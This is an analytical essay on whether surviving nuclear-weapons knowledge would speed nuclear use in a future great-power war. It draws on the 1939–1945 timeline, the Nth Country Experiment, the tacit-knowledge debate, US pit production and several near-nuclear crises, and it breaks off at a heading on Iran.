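# Does surviving nuclear knowledge shorten the time to nuclear use in a great-power war?

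## The claim, the three worlds it compares, and the clock of 1939 to 1945

The United States is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war. It dropped two of them on Japanese cities in August 1945, at the end of a war that had begun almost six years earlier, when no such weapon existed and nobody was certain how to make one. Nine countries hold nuclear weapons today, and others have the scientists and the industry to build them. Governments could in principle dismantle every warhead. They could not dismantle what people have learned about making warheads, and on that fact rests a well-known argument against nuclear disarmament. If the great powers gave up their weapons and later went to war with each other, they would race to rebuild, and since nobody would have to invent anything a second time, the war would turn nuclear sooner than the last one did. (A great-power war is a war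 with at least one of the strongest states of the day on each side.)

The argument is nearly as old as the weapons. Russell and Einstein (1955), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, warned that a peacetime ban on hydrogen bombs would not bind anyone in wartime, and that both sides would start making them "as soon as war broke out" because a side that had them alone would win. Margaret Thatcher, British prime minister through the 1980s, told the broadcaster ITN that even without nuclear weapons the knowledge would remain and a war would set off a race to make them. The economist Thomas Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, drew the same lesson from 1939.

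*Facing the central questions of nuclear disarmament* (Miles 2018) gives a fuller recent version. Aaron Miles argues that in a major war between states able to build the bomb, each would have "tremendous incentives to rearm first" and then to use the weapon to stop the other from catching up. Miles adds that these incentives would be much greater than in the Second World War, and that nuclear use would be far more likely than it is today. The first claim compares a disarmed future with a past in which the bomb was unknown, and the second compares it with a present in which there are many bombs, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

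### Two kinds of nuclear-free world

"A world without nuclear weapons" could mean two different things. In a *never-invented world*, like that of 1939, nobody yet knows how to build a nuclear weapon. In a *disarmed world*, governments have dismantled all their nuclear weapons, but the knowledge of how to build them survives. Both differ from today's *armed world*, in which several states hold usable weapons.

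The faster states could rebuild nuclear weapons, the closer a disarmed world would be to an armed one. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) that the existing nuclear powers and a growing number of other advanced states could build them within "a few months or few years" of a national decision. The committee therefore wrote of prohibiting nuclear weapons and avoided the words "eliminate" and "abolish".

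A state that could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not done so is a *latent nuclear state*. Schelling compared its bomb to the Swiss army, which hardly exists on an ordinary day but could exist tomorrow if the government decided today. On this view, it is more useful to ask how many weapons such a state could produce, and by when, than whether it "has the bomb". When a latent state that has promised not to have nuclear weapons starts building them, openly or in secret, strategists call the move *breakout*. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) traces the worry about breakout to 1946, when the American planners of an international atomic authority conceded that no guard force could stop a government from seizing the nuclear plants on its own soil.

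Building a bomb requires both knowledge and *fissile material*, which means enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the lighter form that a bomb requires, and enrichment is the slow process of concentrating it. Plutonium is made by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then extracted chemically. Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues, in *Fissile materials*, call access to these materials the main technical barrier between a state and a nuclear weapon. A disarmed world might inherit plenty of both. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an expert group that tracks the stocks, counted about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025 in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Some of that material is now inside weapons. Whether disarmament would eliminate it or only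 move it into guarded stores could affect the speed of rearmament as much as the knowledge physicists retain.

A disarmed world, then, ought to reach nuclear use faster than a never-invented world, since inventing takes time, but more slowly than an armed world. The National Academy of Sciences committee regarded full disarmament as an extension of taking missiles off alert, one that would lengthen the time needed to ready a nuclear attack from hours or days to months or years.

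The claim that a disarmed world would see nuclear use sooner than the present one makes sense only if "sooner" refers to something other than the shortest possible time. Leaders who already had weapons might hold back through an entire war for fear of retaliation, while leaders in a disarmed world might fire the first bomb they produced. This is roughly what Miles has in mind. It may be right, but it is a claim about what leaders would decide, so estimates of how quickly engineers can work won't settle it.

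### The four parts of the clock

*Time to first use* is the time from the outbreak of a war to the first nuclear attack in it. It has four parts:

1. deciding to build a weapon;
2. building it, which includes producing the fissile material;
3. making it deliverable, so that an aircraft or a missile can carry it to a target;
4. deciding to use it.

The parts can overlap, so the total may be less than their sum. The *rebuild time*, which most discussions of disarmament quote, is the time it takes to build a weapon and make it deliverable. A short rebuild time does not guarantee a short time to first use, because a government may wait before it starts and again after it finishes.

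Surviving knowledge mainly affects the building and the delivery. Engineers who know that a design works can skip the experiments that led to it and the methods that failed. Fear of a rival mainly affects the decisions to build a bomb and to use it. A government that thinks its enemy is building a bomb has a reason to start its own and, once it has one, a reason to use it before the enemy's is ready. In an armed world the first three parts are over before the war begins, so the time to nuclear use depends on the decision to use.

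The division is slightly too neat, because knowing that a bomb is possible also makes it easier to decide to build one. The history of the first bomb shows how much delay doubt can cause.

### From Poland to Hiroshima

The dates below come from *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's history of the programme that built the first bombs. The committee's advice of 1 June comes instead from a participant's memoir, discussed later.

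| Part | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to build | 1 September 1939: Germany invades Poland | 19 January 1942: President Roosevelt approves production of a bomb | about 28½ months |
| Building | 19 January 1942 | 16 July 1945: Trinity, the first nuclear test | about 42 months |
| Making it deliverable | September 1944: a bomber squadron begins practice drops with dummy bombs | 6 August 1945: Hiroshima | mostly overlaps with building |
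| Deciding to use it | 1 June 1945: an advisory committee recommends use | 25 July 1945: the order to strike | overlaps with building |
| From first test to first use | 16 July 1945 | 6 August 1945 | 21 days |

About 71 months passed between the outbreak of the war and the first use of an atomic bomb. Some 40 per cent of that time had gone by before anyone in authority approved making a bomb, and about one per cent separated the first test from the first attack.

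The Allies feared a German bomb from the start. Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Britain, warned in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that Germany might well be working on one, since the relevant theory was already in print. No shelter would protect against it. The best answer they could see was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb", and since production would take months at the least, it would be too late to begin once Germany had one. Roosevelt had already started uranium research in the United States in October 1939, after a letter from Einstein, on the ground that the country could not risk leaving such a weapon to Hitler alone. This fear was enough to start Allied work even though it turned out to be misplaced. Gosling records that the German effort never left the laboratory and had foundered by the middle of 1942, which the Allies did not find out until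 late in the war.

Although the fear came early, the decision took 28 months, largely because scientists doubted that a bomb was feasible. American scientists spent 1941 establishing that it was. The National Academy of Sciences produced three reports that year, and the British MAUD committee concluded in July that a bomb could be built. Nobody in a disarmed world would have to spend that time. The United States was also at peace until December 1941, and it used the bomb 44 months after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

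The start of work on building the bomb is harder to date than the table suggests. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, from which the Manhattan Project took its name, on 13 August 1942, 35 months before Trinity. Schelling, who counts from 1940, says about five years. On either count, producing fissile material took much of the time. By February 1944 the separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was sending its first 200 grams of uranium-235 to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The first plutonium arrived there a year later, and Trinity followed within six months. In August 1944 Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, told the Army's chief of staff that a uranium bomb would almost certainly be ready by 1 August 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima five days after that date, although by then it had a new president and Germany had surrendered. It looks very much as though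 the pace of production determined the timetable and political decisions were made to fit it.

The account of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, supports this. Stimson (1947) wrote in *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb* that the common objective throughout was "to be the first to produce an atomic weapon and use it", and that from 1941 to 1945 he never heard the president or any other responsible member of the government suggest leaving it unused. He was writing to defend the bombing, so his explanation of the reasons for it needs some caution, but the dates fit his account. Some of the project's scientists proposed a demonstration instead, and the advisory committee rejected the idea in June, before a bomb was ready.

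Historians still disagree about what President Truman decided and when. Winters writes in *Truman Decides* that Truman settled the matter on the afternoon of 24 July, after a week of discussion. Wellerstein says in an interview with Will Thomas, *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history* (2026), that he has seen no contemporary evidence that Truman saw the final strike order, which Stimson and General George Marshall approved. On either account, the final decision added almost no time to the 1939 to 1945 clock.

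The 21 days between the Trinity test and the bombing of Hiroshima do not measure how long it takes to turn a successful test into a usable weapon, because the two bombs had different designs. Trinity tested a plutonium bomb, while the Hiroshima bomb was an untested uranium weapon of a simpler design. The design tested at Trinity was used on Nagasaki on 9 August, 24 days after the test. The 21-day interval was so short because the aircraft, the crews and the intention to attack were already in place.

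### Only one side had a bomb

The war of 1939 to 1945 is a single case, and it is especially weak evidence about a war in which both sides know how to build the weapon, because in 1945 only one side was close to having it. Japan's research had lost priority because of wartime shortages. Britain had the ideas but lacked the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival, and the United States built its plants out of reach of enemy bombers. A belligerent rebuilding within range of enemy missiles would lack that protection, and its programme might go slower than the Manhattan Project even though its engineers already knew how to build the weapon.

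The decision to use the bomb is an even worse guide. *Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening a reply that the attacker would not want to suffer. This requires a *second-strike force*, nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used in reply. Submarines at sea are the usual example. If both sides have such a force, neither gains by striking first in a crisis, a condition strategists call *crisis stability*. Miles observes that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals by about 85 per cent while taking care to keep the ability to strike back.

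American leaders in 1945 had no such reply to consider. They also did not think of the bomb as a special kind of weapon. Stimson called it "as legitimate as any other" explosive of modern war. We cannot infer from 1945 what a government would do if it finished first but its enemy might be only weeks behind, or might already be hiding a bomb. The government might strike at once, as Schelling fears. It might also treat its bomb as a counter-threat, which is how Frisch and Peierls first conceived of theirs, worth having even for a government with no plan to attack with it.

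The war offers somewhat better guidance on building the bomb. In April 1945 Stimson told Truman that easier and cheaper methods were extremely probable, and that a large nation would one day be able to make atomic bombs "in a much shorter time".

### Sooner, and likelier

Suppose the prediction is right and a war in a disarmed world would turn nuclear sooner than the Second World War did. It would not follow that nuclear use was more likely overall. The chance of nuclear use over some period is, roughly, the chance of a great-power war multiplied by the chance that such a war turns nuclear:

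P(use) = P(war) × P(use, given war)

The speed of rebuilding affects the second factor, because a war may end before the bomb is ready. Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, ten weeks before the Trinity test, so the bomb was never used against it, although the builders had started work with Germany in mind. If rebuilding takes less time, fewer wars will end before a bomb is ready.

Politicians often confuse the first factor, how often wars happen, with the second, how fast they escalate. Thatcher, in *TV Interview for CNN*, said that getting rid of nuclear weapons would make a conventional war more likely, and that such a war would go nuclear "the moment it started". Taken literally, the second claim cannot be true of a disarmed world, where somebody would have to build a weapon first. The National Academy of Sciences committee thought that the ability to rebuild could discourage war, since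 each side would fear that the other might acquire nuclear weapons and use them if the fighting dragged on.

If that is right, the same fact that makes nuclear use come sooner in a war could make the war less likely to happen. In an invented example, if great powers fought each other once every fifty years and half their wars turned nuclear, there would be one nuclear war per century on average. If they fought once every two hundred years and every war turned nuclear within months, nuclear use would come sooner in a war, but nuclear wars would happen half as often, once every two centuries.

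## How long it takes to build a weapon when the knowledge survives

A state that decided to rebuild nuclear weapons would have to obtain fissile material, recover a working design, manufacture and assemble the parts, and fit the weapon to an aircraft or a missile. Surviving knowledge shortens some of these steps much more than others.

Surviving knowledge helps least with producing fissile material. When the Manhattan Project began, nobody knew which production method would succeed, so its managers backed several at once. A rebuilding state would know which methods work and could choose one. Unless it had kept a stockpile of material, it would still have to build a plant or restart an old one, then wait for the plant to produce the material. Delivery ought to be quicker, since a great power that gave up its warheads would presumably keep bombers and missiles for conventional war, but those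 bombers and missiles would save more time than the surviving knowledge would.

Most of the debate is about design and manufacture. An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that a few beginners can design a weapon from published papers, but a sociological study from the 1990s argues that papers are not enough to build one.

### Three physicists and a library

In May 1964 the Livermore Radiation Laboratory in California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment. Four countries then had the bomb, and officials in Washington wanted to know how easily others could build one. According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the purpose was to see whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design using only unclassified work.

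Two young physicists on one-year appointments, D. A. Dobson and D. N. Pipkorn, began the work half-time. R. W. Selden, an Army research associate, joined them in March 1965. They could use the laboratory's computers, and they could request experiments, but only in writing. A committee of senior staff stood in for the support groups a real country would have had, and wrote back with results. The laboratory kept the three away from colleagues who knew about weapon design so that nobody could give them hints.

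The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The three finished their design in December 1966, after about two and a half years, and the experiment formally closed in April 1967. Frank puts the total effort at three man-years. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts that a Livermore weapons designer eventually told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

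They could probably have gone faster. In their part of the official report, they wrote that a simpler design would have been ready much sooner, that working part-time had broken their continuity, and that they had kept underestimating how long the remaining calculations would take. Wording the written requests also took a lot of time. They added that, unlike the scientists of 1943, they knew a bomb could be built and had a large body of research published since 1945.

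The result was a design on paper. Nobody produced fissile material, machined a part or assembled anything, and Frank treats producing the material as a separate problem. The designers also had better help than a beginner could expect, because the people who answered their questions had been designing nuclear weapons for years. On the other hand, a real programme would have employed more than three people, and its designers could have talked to their engineers instead of writing to them.

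The experiment gives a rough ceiling of two or three years for a tiny team to design a weapon starting from nothing. A former nuclear power with tested designs in its archives should need much less time. Nautilus concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. That seems fair about design, but the country would still have to build the weapon before it could use it.

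### Skills that nobody wrote down

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn and pass on through practice and that documents do not capture, such as how to ride a bicycle. University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons depend on it. Such skills disappear if the people who have them die without teaching anyone, even if diagrams and textbooks survive. If weapons design stopped and no younger generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them back would partly have to reinvent them. The chapter version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* suggests a gap of about two generations.

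Part of Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is how badly the first bomb-builders underestimated the work. By early 1943 physicists understood the principle of the bomb and most of the relevant physics, and they expected the rest to be easy. Mackenzie and Spinardi write that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too simple. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

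The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. The work they described was a craft. Computer models only approximated what happened in an explosion, so younger designers took their results to older ones who had seen many tests. The factories relied on the same judgement. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 queries a month for each type of weapon about whether a nicked or scratched part would do. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote one specialist who wrote that documentation "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal, the historian Dennis says that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about fifty fully experienced designers, and that training one took roughly ten years.

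This testimony should be discounted somewhat. Many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that their judgement could not survive without tests supported their position. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error. A government rearming in the middle of a war would presumably settle for a cruder, heavier weapon, whose physics leaves more room for error.

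Two attempts to work from other people's documents test the argument more directly. The Livermore laboratory opened in September 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's written records. Its first two tests failed, and it had no success until March 1955. Dennis treats this as a strong example of missing skill, but Livermore had deliberately departed from what Los Alamos had done, so the failures may only show that new approaches are risky.

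Pakistan is a better test. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked, and the Pakistanis still took several years to master it. Dennis, who is cautious about the press reports he relies on, adds that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and he thinks the gift did little to speed up the program. If this is accurate, Pakistan had a proven design and some fissile material but few people who knew how to turn them into a weapon, and that shortage was enough to delay it by years.

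Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives one rough measure of how long it takes to replace a missing skill. Iranian engineers had the materials and a good deal of information for making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but many of the centrifuges destroyed themselves because of a small lapse in how technicians handled the parts. Finding the cause took trial and error, and probably weeks of work. A programme that had to solve twenty such problems one after another would lose a year or so, and one with enough staff to work on them in parallel would lose less. This fits Dennis's general judgement that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

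Some of the skill would also survive the loss of the weapons. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreign weapons experts. They trained their own people, often by sending scientists to civilian laboratories abroad. South Africa, which built its own bombs and later dismantled them, had sent five of its laboratory heads to train at one American laboratory. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people can learn much of what a bomb-builder needs to know by working in nuclear power stations and conventional weapons industries. They also concede that a crude weapon might be possible without the long development that every well-documented programme went through. Nobody has openly tried this, so it is unclear how much time it would save.

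### Why the later programmes were no faster

If lack of knowledge had been the main obstacle to the first bomb, later programmes should have taken less time. The dates in this table come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, who warn that they are approximate.

| Country | Start | First test | Duration | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 years | none |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years | a spy's detailed description of the American bomb |
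| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 years | scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 years | scientists who had worked on fissile material in the war, but not on the weapon |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 years | Soviet training and plant designs, but little about the weapon |

The most striking case is the Soviet programme, which took slightly longer than the Manhattan Project even though Stalin gave it enormous priority and its designers set out to copy an American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed the Soviet Union a diagram and description of that bomb shortly before the Americans tested it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet work, first asked for 70 people for his design centre but needed many times that number. He recalled that his colleagues "had to do all the same calculations and experiments".

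Unlike the Soviet team, the British had personal experience, because more than twenty of their scientists had served at Los Alamos. Some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping that Britain could repeat the American work without the same labour. It could not, because they had taken part in only some of the laboratory's work, and they knew what the finished product should be like but not how to make it. A 1944 plan had provided for fewer than 400 people to cover all of Britain's atomic research. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon itself.

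One explanation is that the later programmes had less money and a lower priority. Other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled people, and Britain could spend less on producing fissile material. The French programme faced serious political opposition to having a bomb at all. It employed about 750 people on the weapons project in 1957, not counting those making plutonium, and that number tripled in the next two years. China was much poorer than the others and lost its Soviet advisers in 1960. Its programme drew in several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for uranium.

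The absence of a war plausibly explains the British and French pace. It explains the Soviet pace less well, because Stalin's government acted as if the matter were urgent. The Soviet Union more likely took as long as it did because it was in ruins and had to create an entire atomic industry.

Every programme in the table had to create its own supply of fissile material, and the dates don't separate that work from designing the weapon. This limits what anyone can learn from the table about lost skills. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000, far more than ever worked on the bomb's design. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that there is no way to tell how long the weapon alone would have taken if the fissile material had been there from the start, and they reject any conclusion of the form "it takes x months or years to design a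 nuclear weapon".

The knowledge still helped the Soviet team. The Americans had saved time by pursuing several approaches at once, most of which they could have skipped if they had known the answer. The Soviet team knew what had worked and could concentrate on it. This seems to have reduced the money and people they needed more than the time, which may be how a devastated country did in four years what the richest country in the world had done in three. A great power that combined today's knowledge with an effort on the American scale might well take less than three years, though no country has tried.

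Two further facts count against the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge argument. The first tests of all five programmes seem to have worked, so the newcomers were slow but competent. Every newcomer except France also moved faster than the United States from the atomic bomb to the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. This step took the United States seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. All five already had trained staff and working plants, which makes this step a better comparison for a recently disarmed power than the start of a first programme.

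Tools have also improved since then. By the mid-1990s anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, along with much of the specialised equipment that the early programmes had to make for themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi counter that Iraq bought a lot of this equipment and still had not built a bomb by 1991, largely because it lacked skilled people. But Iraq had never built one before, and an Israeli air raid had destroyed one of its reactors, so it is a poor guide to what France or Russia could do with the same equipment.

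### What the United States has forgotten

All of these countries were building their first weapons. There is little direct evidence about relearning how to build them, because no country has disarmed and then rearmed. The closest evidence comes from the United States, which never gave up its weapons but stopped making certain parts of them.

The best-known case is Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. When it needed more in the 2000s to refurbish the warhead, nearly all the staff who understood the process had gone, and few records remained. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that the difficulties had added $69 million to the cost and delayed the work by at least a year. Los Alamos later explained that the old process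 had relied on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew would have left it out.

A similar gap closed in November 2026. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announces that the Y-12 plant in Tennessee can again produce a special alloy that American warheads require. The country had relied on old stock for two decades. Relearning how to make the alloy did not necessarily take that long, because the stock was sufficient for much of that period and there was no reason to hurry.

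The plutonium core of a warhead, called a *pit*, has proved a much larger and more expensive problem. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the United States has not made pits in significant numbers since 1989, when federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant near Denver over environmental crimes. The government later demolished the plant. Over the two decades to 2023, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, drew up and abandoned four plans for a replacement, according to Physics Today's *Despite unknowns, NNSA plunges ahead on plutonium pits* (2023). The plan that followed is to make 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. GAO thinks it is probably the largest investment the agency has ever made in weapons production.

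By 2026 the results were still modest. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress in April that Los Alamos had "just begun" production (Salem, *EnergySec*, 2026). The law had required at least ten pits in the 2024 fiscal year and twenty in the next, but the agency declined to tell The Washington Times (2025) whether it had met the requirement. The Savannah River plant should be complete in September 2035 and cost more than $22 billion (Liang, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, 2026). An internal memo in February 2026 nevertheless called for Los Alamos alone to make 60 pits a year by the end of 2028. The agency still had no integrated master schedule for the work, a gap auditors first pointed out in 2020 (Breaking Defense, *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023*, 2026).

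Thirty-seven years after the raid on Rocky Flats, the United States, which has the longest experience of nuclear weapons, has not restored production of their cores to anything near the old scale. It would be a mistake to treat this as a rebuild time, because much of the delay has come from construction, shortages of equipment for handling radioactive materials and changes of plan, and little of it seems to come from forgotten physics. The agency also has to meet peacetime safety standards. One mishandling of plutonium at Los Alamos in 2011 led to a shutdown of several years, but a government at war might have kept working.

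The agency has also had little need to hurry. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that it is rushing to fix a problem that does not exist. The pits in the current stockpile are roughly 37 to 48 years old. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2006 that most would last at least a century, and its latest study, from 2025, found no imminent risk from ageing, as Spaulding and Asplund report. The agency is trying to produce dozens of certified pits a year for weapons that will sit in storage for decades, whereas a country at war might want three or four bombs that would work next month.

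But the comparison also understates the difficulty, because the American laboratories kept their budgets, their archives and many of their people throughout. A disarmed state might have none of these after thirty years.

A rearming state would also have nobody who had seen a nuclear explosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that during a three-year pause in American testing that began in 1958, designers grew more confident in their computer programs as older colleagues left. When testing resumed, they found that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on some weapons. In 1993, as the United States was giving up tests again, Los Alamos gathered 22 of its leading current and former staff to discuss the future. One of them, warning about false confidence, predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". Such confidence could be dangerous in a rearmed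 state too, but it would not necessarily slow the state down. A government in a hurry could use an untested design, as the United States did at Hiroshima.

### Three starting points

The time it takes to rebuild depends so much on what a state still has when it decides to start that a single figure is of little use. Suppose three great powers in a disarmed world all know how nuclear weapons work. The first has fissile material in guarded stores and an experienced weapons staff. The second has no weapons material, but its plants that make fuel for power reactors could be turned to military use. The third has neither weapons material nor such plants.

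| What the state still has | Time to a first weapon | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fissile material and experienced staff | days or weeks, up to some months | proposals by Mazarr and RAND, in Ford |
| Working fuel plants, no weapons material | a few months to a few years | National Academy of Sciences estimate |
| Neither | 3 to 9 years | the five national programmes above |

The shortest estimates come from people who wanted disarmed states to be able to rearm quickly. In 1997 the political scientist Michael Mazarr described what he called virtual nuclear arsenals. Governments would take their weapons apart, keep the pieces and be ready to reassemble "a few dozen weapons" in "a few days or weeks". If they had destroyed the warheads and kept only the nuclear material, they would have to manufacture new parts, which would take more than a few days.

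Two analysts at RAND, a research institute that works for the US Air Force, suggested in 1993 that the great powers should plan to be able to rebuild many hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, in "a matter of months". The first few would be ready sooner. Ford quotes both figures from proposals, so they describe a readiness that governments would have to pay for and practise, and that nobody has measured.

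For the state with fuel plants, the National Academy of Sciences committee's estimate seems the right order of magnitude, though it covered advanced countries in general. The time would depend mainly on how fast the plants could produce material. Design and manufacture could proceed at the same time, so even a team that had to relearn how to build weapons might not delay the first bomb.

For the state with neither, the lower figure of three years comes from the Manhattan Project, which had almost unlimited money, and the higher figure of nine comes from China, which had very little. Better tools and a larger effort could reduce the lower figure somewhat, while enemy bombing could raise either one.

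Suppose all three states decided to rearm on the first day of a war that lasted 71 months, the time from the start of the Second World War to the first use of a nuclear weapon. The state with stored material would have a bomb within the first few months. The state with fuel plants would have one within the first few years, but probably not in time for a war that ended after six months. The state with neither would have one halfway through the war if it worked at the American pace, and three years after the war ended if it worked at the Chinese pace.

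Even at the American pace, the bomb would arrive nearly three years earlier than it did in 1945. Most of that gain comes from skipping the 28 months of doubt before Roosevelt approved a bomb, not from faster engineering. This is the only saving that a loss of skill could not undo because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede, it is hard to imagine people ceasing to believe that nuclear weapons can be made.

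The other savings might shrink with time. A power that dismantled its last warhead this year would start from the best of the three positions, since the material would still exist and the designers would still be alive. If it trained no successors, it would lose most of its experienced people over the next thirty or forty years, even if it kept the plutonium. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Ford's warning that such expertise can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". The state would then resemble Pakistan in the 1980s, with a proven design, some material and several years of work ahead of it.

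*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, with dismantling the warheads only one part of that process. Without this wider unmaking, the former nuclear powers could rebuild weapons in weeks or months if a great-power war broke out in the first decades after disarmament. In a later war, rebuilding might take years.

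## What states close to a bomb have done under threat or attack

All these times are measured from a decision to build, and the argument rests on the assumption that a war would prompt that decision at once. No disarmed great power has had to make that decision. Several smaller states have been close to having a bomb when an enemy threatened or attacked them, and their responses varied.

### Israel in 1967

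In mid-May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert, on Israel's border, and a week later it closed the straits that linked Israel's southern port to the Red Sea. Israel had a reactor, built with French help, and a plutonium separation plant at Dimona. Its engineers had been working on a weapon, but as far as outsiders know they had never assembled a complete one.

The fullest account of Israel's nuclear preparations in the 1967 crisis is the recollection of one man, Yitzhak Yaakov, who had overseen weapons development for the Israeli army. More than thirty years later, he described a plan called Samson to the historian Avner Cohen. If the war went badly, helicopters would carry a nuclear device to a mountain top in the Sinai, and soldiers would set it off as a warning to Egypt. Engineers improvised a device in the days before Israel attacked on 5 June, about three weeks after the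 crisis began. Israel won the war in six days and never ordered the detonation.

Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so no official record confirms the story. Cohen had already reported the hasty assembly in 1998, before the interviews, which makes that part more credible than the details about the mountaintop.

The three weeks cover only the last step. Work on Dimona had begun in the late 1950s, so Israel needed most of a decade to reach the point where it could improvise. The crisis did prompt the final assembly, which largely fits the argument. But Israel planned a demonstration, and only if it was losing. That is closer to the counter-threat Frisch and Peierls had in mind than to an attack on a city.

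Egyptian reconnaissance aircraft flew over the Dimona reactor during the crisis. Israeli commanders feared that bombers would follow, which gave them another reason to attack first.

### Iraq's crash programme

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Within weeks Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries, ordered a crash programme to produce a bomb by April 1991. Iraq had spent years trying to enrich uranium in secret and had produced little, but it had a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium in fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors.

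That fuel was under *safeguards*, the inspections and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that civilian material stays in civilian use. Inspectors came about every six months. The Iraqis planned to cut up the fuel between visits, extract the uranium chemically, enrich some of it further in a small set of centrifuges and make a bomb core. The American planners in Ford's history had feared this kind of seizure in 1946.

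In November 1990 the inspectors found all the fuel in place. On 17 January 1991 an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq. The raids damaged the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, where the Iraqis planned to do the extraction, before they had started cutting up the fuel. After the war the IAEA had the fuel shipped out of the country. The agency did not learn the full plan until 1995, when Kamel defected to Jordan.

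Iraq would probably have missed its deadline anyway, because it had not built the centrifuges for the last stage of enrichment or finished its weapon design. Even on schedule, the bomb would have come too late. The programme needed about eight months, but the bombing started after five and a half, and the fighting stopped at the end of February.

Iraq is the clearest case of a government rushing to build a bomb because of a war. But Saddam Hussein had wanted a bomb for years, and the war changed his timetable more than his aim.

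### India and Pakistan before 1998

Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, weeks after losing a war with India. It started with very little and took more than a decade to become able to build a bomb. India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, called it peaceful, and did not test again for 24 years.

India and Pakistan came close to war in the winter of 1986 to 1987, when India held a huge military exercise near the border, and again in 1990 over an uprising in Kashmir. Before they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, a CIA director estimated that either country could assemble one within days. The argument implies that a crisis should have made both governments rush to do so. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 1993 that Pakistan had readied nuclear weapons during the Kashmir crisis, but American diplomats who had served in the region disputed this, and nobody has established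 that either country readied any.

A short assembly time may have made waiting easier. A government that needs only a few days to build a weapon can leave the parts in storage until the fighting starts, or until it is losing, whereas one that needs a year has to decide long before it knows whether there will be a war.

The two countries finally tested in peacetime. India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, soon after an election brought to power a party that wanted the country to be openly nuclear. Pakistan followed on 28 May, 17 days after the first Indian test, using tunnels it had prepared years before. It had held back from testing during two earlier crises in which war seemed possible. This fits the view that governments act faster out of fear of a rival's bomb than out of fear of war, though Pakistan's leaders were also under strong public pressure to reply.

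### Iran's uranium

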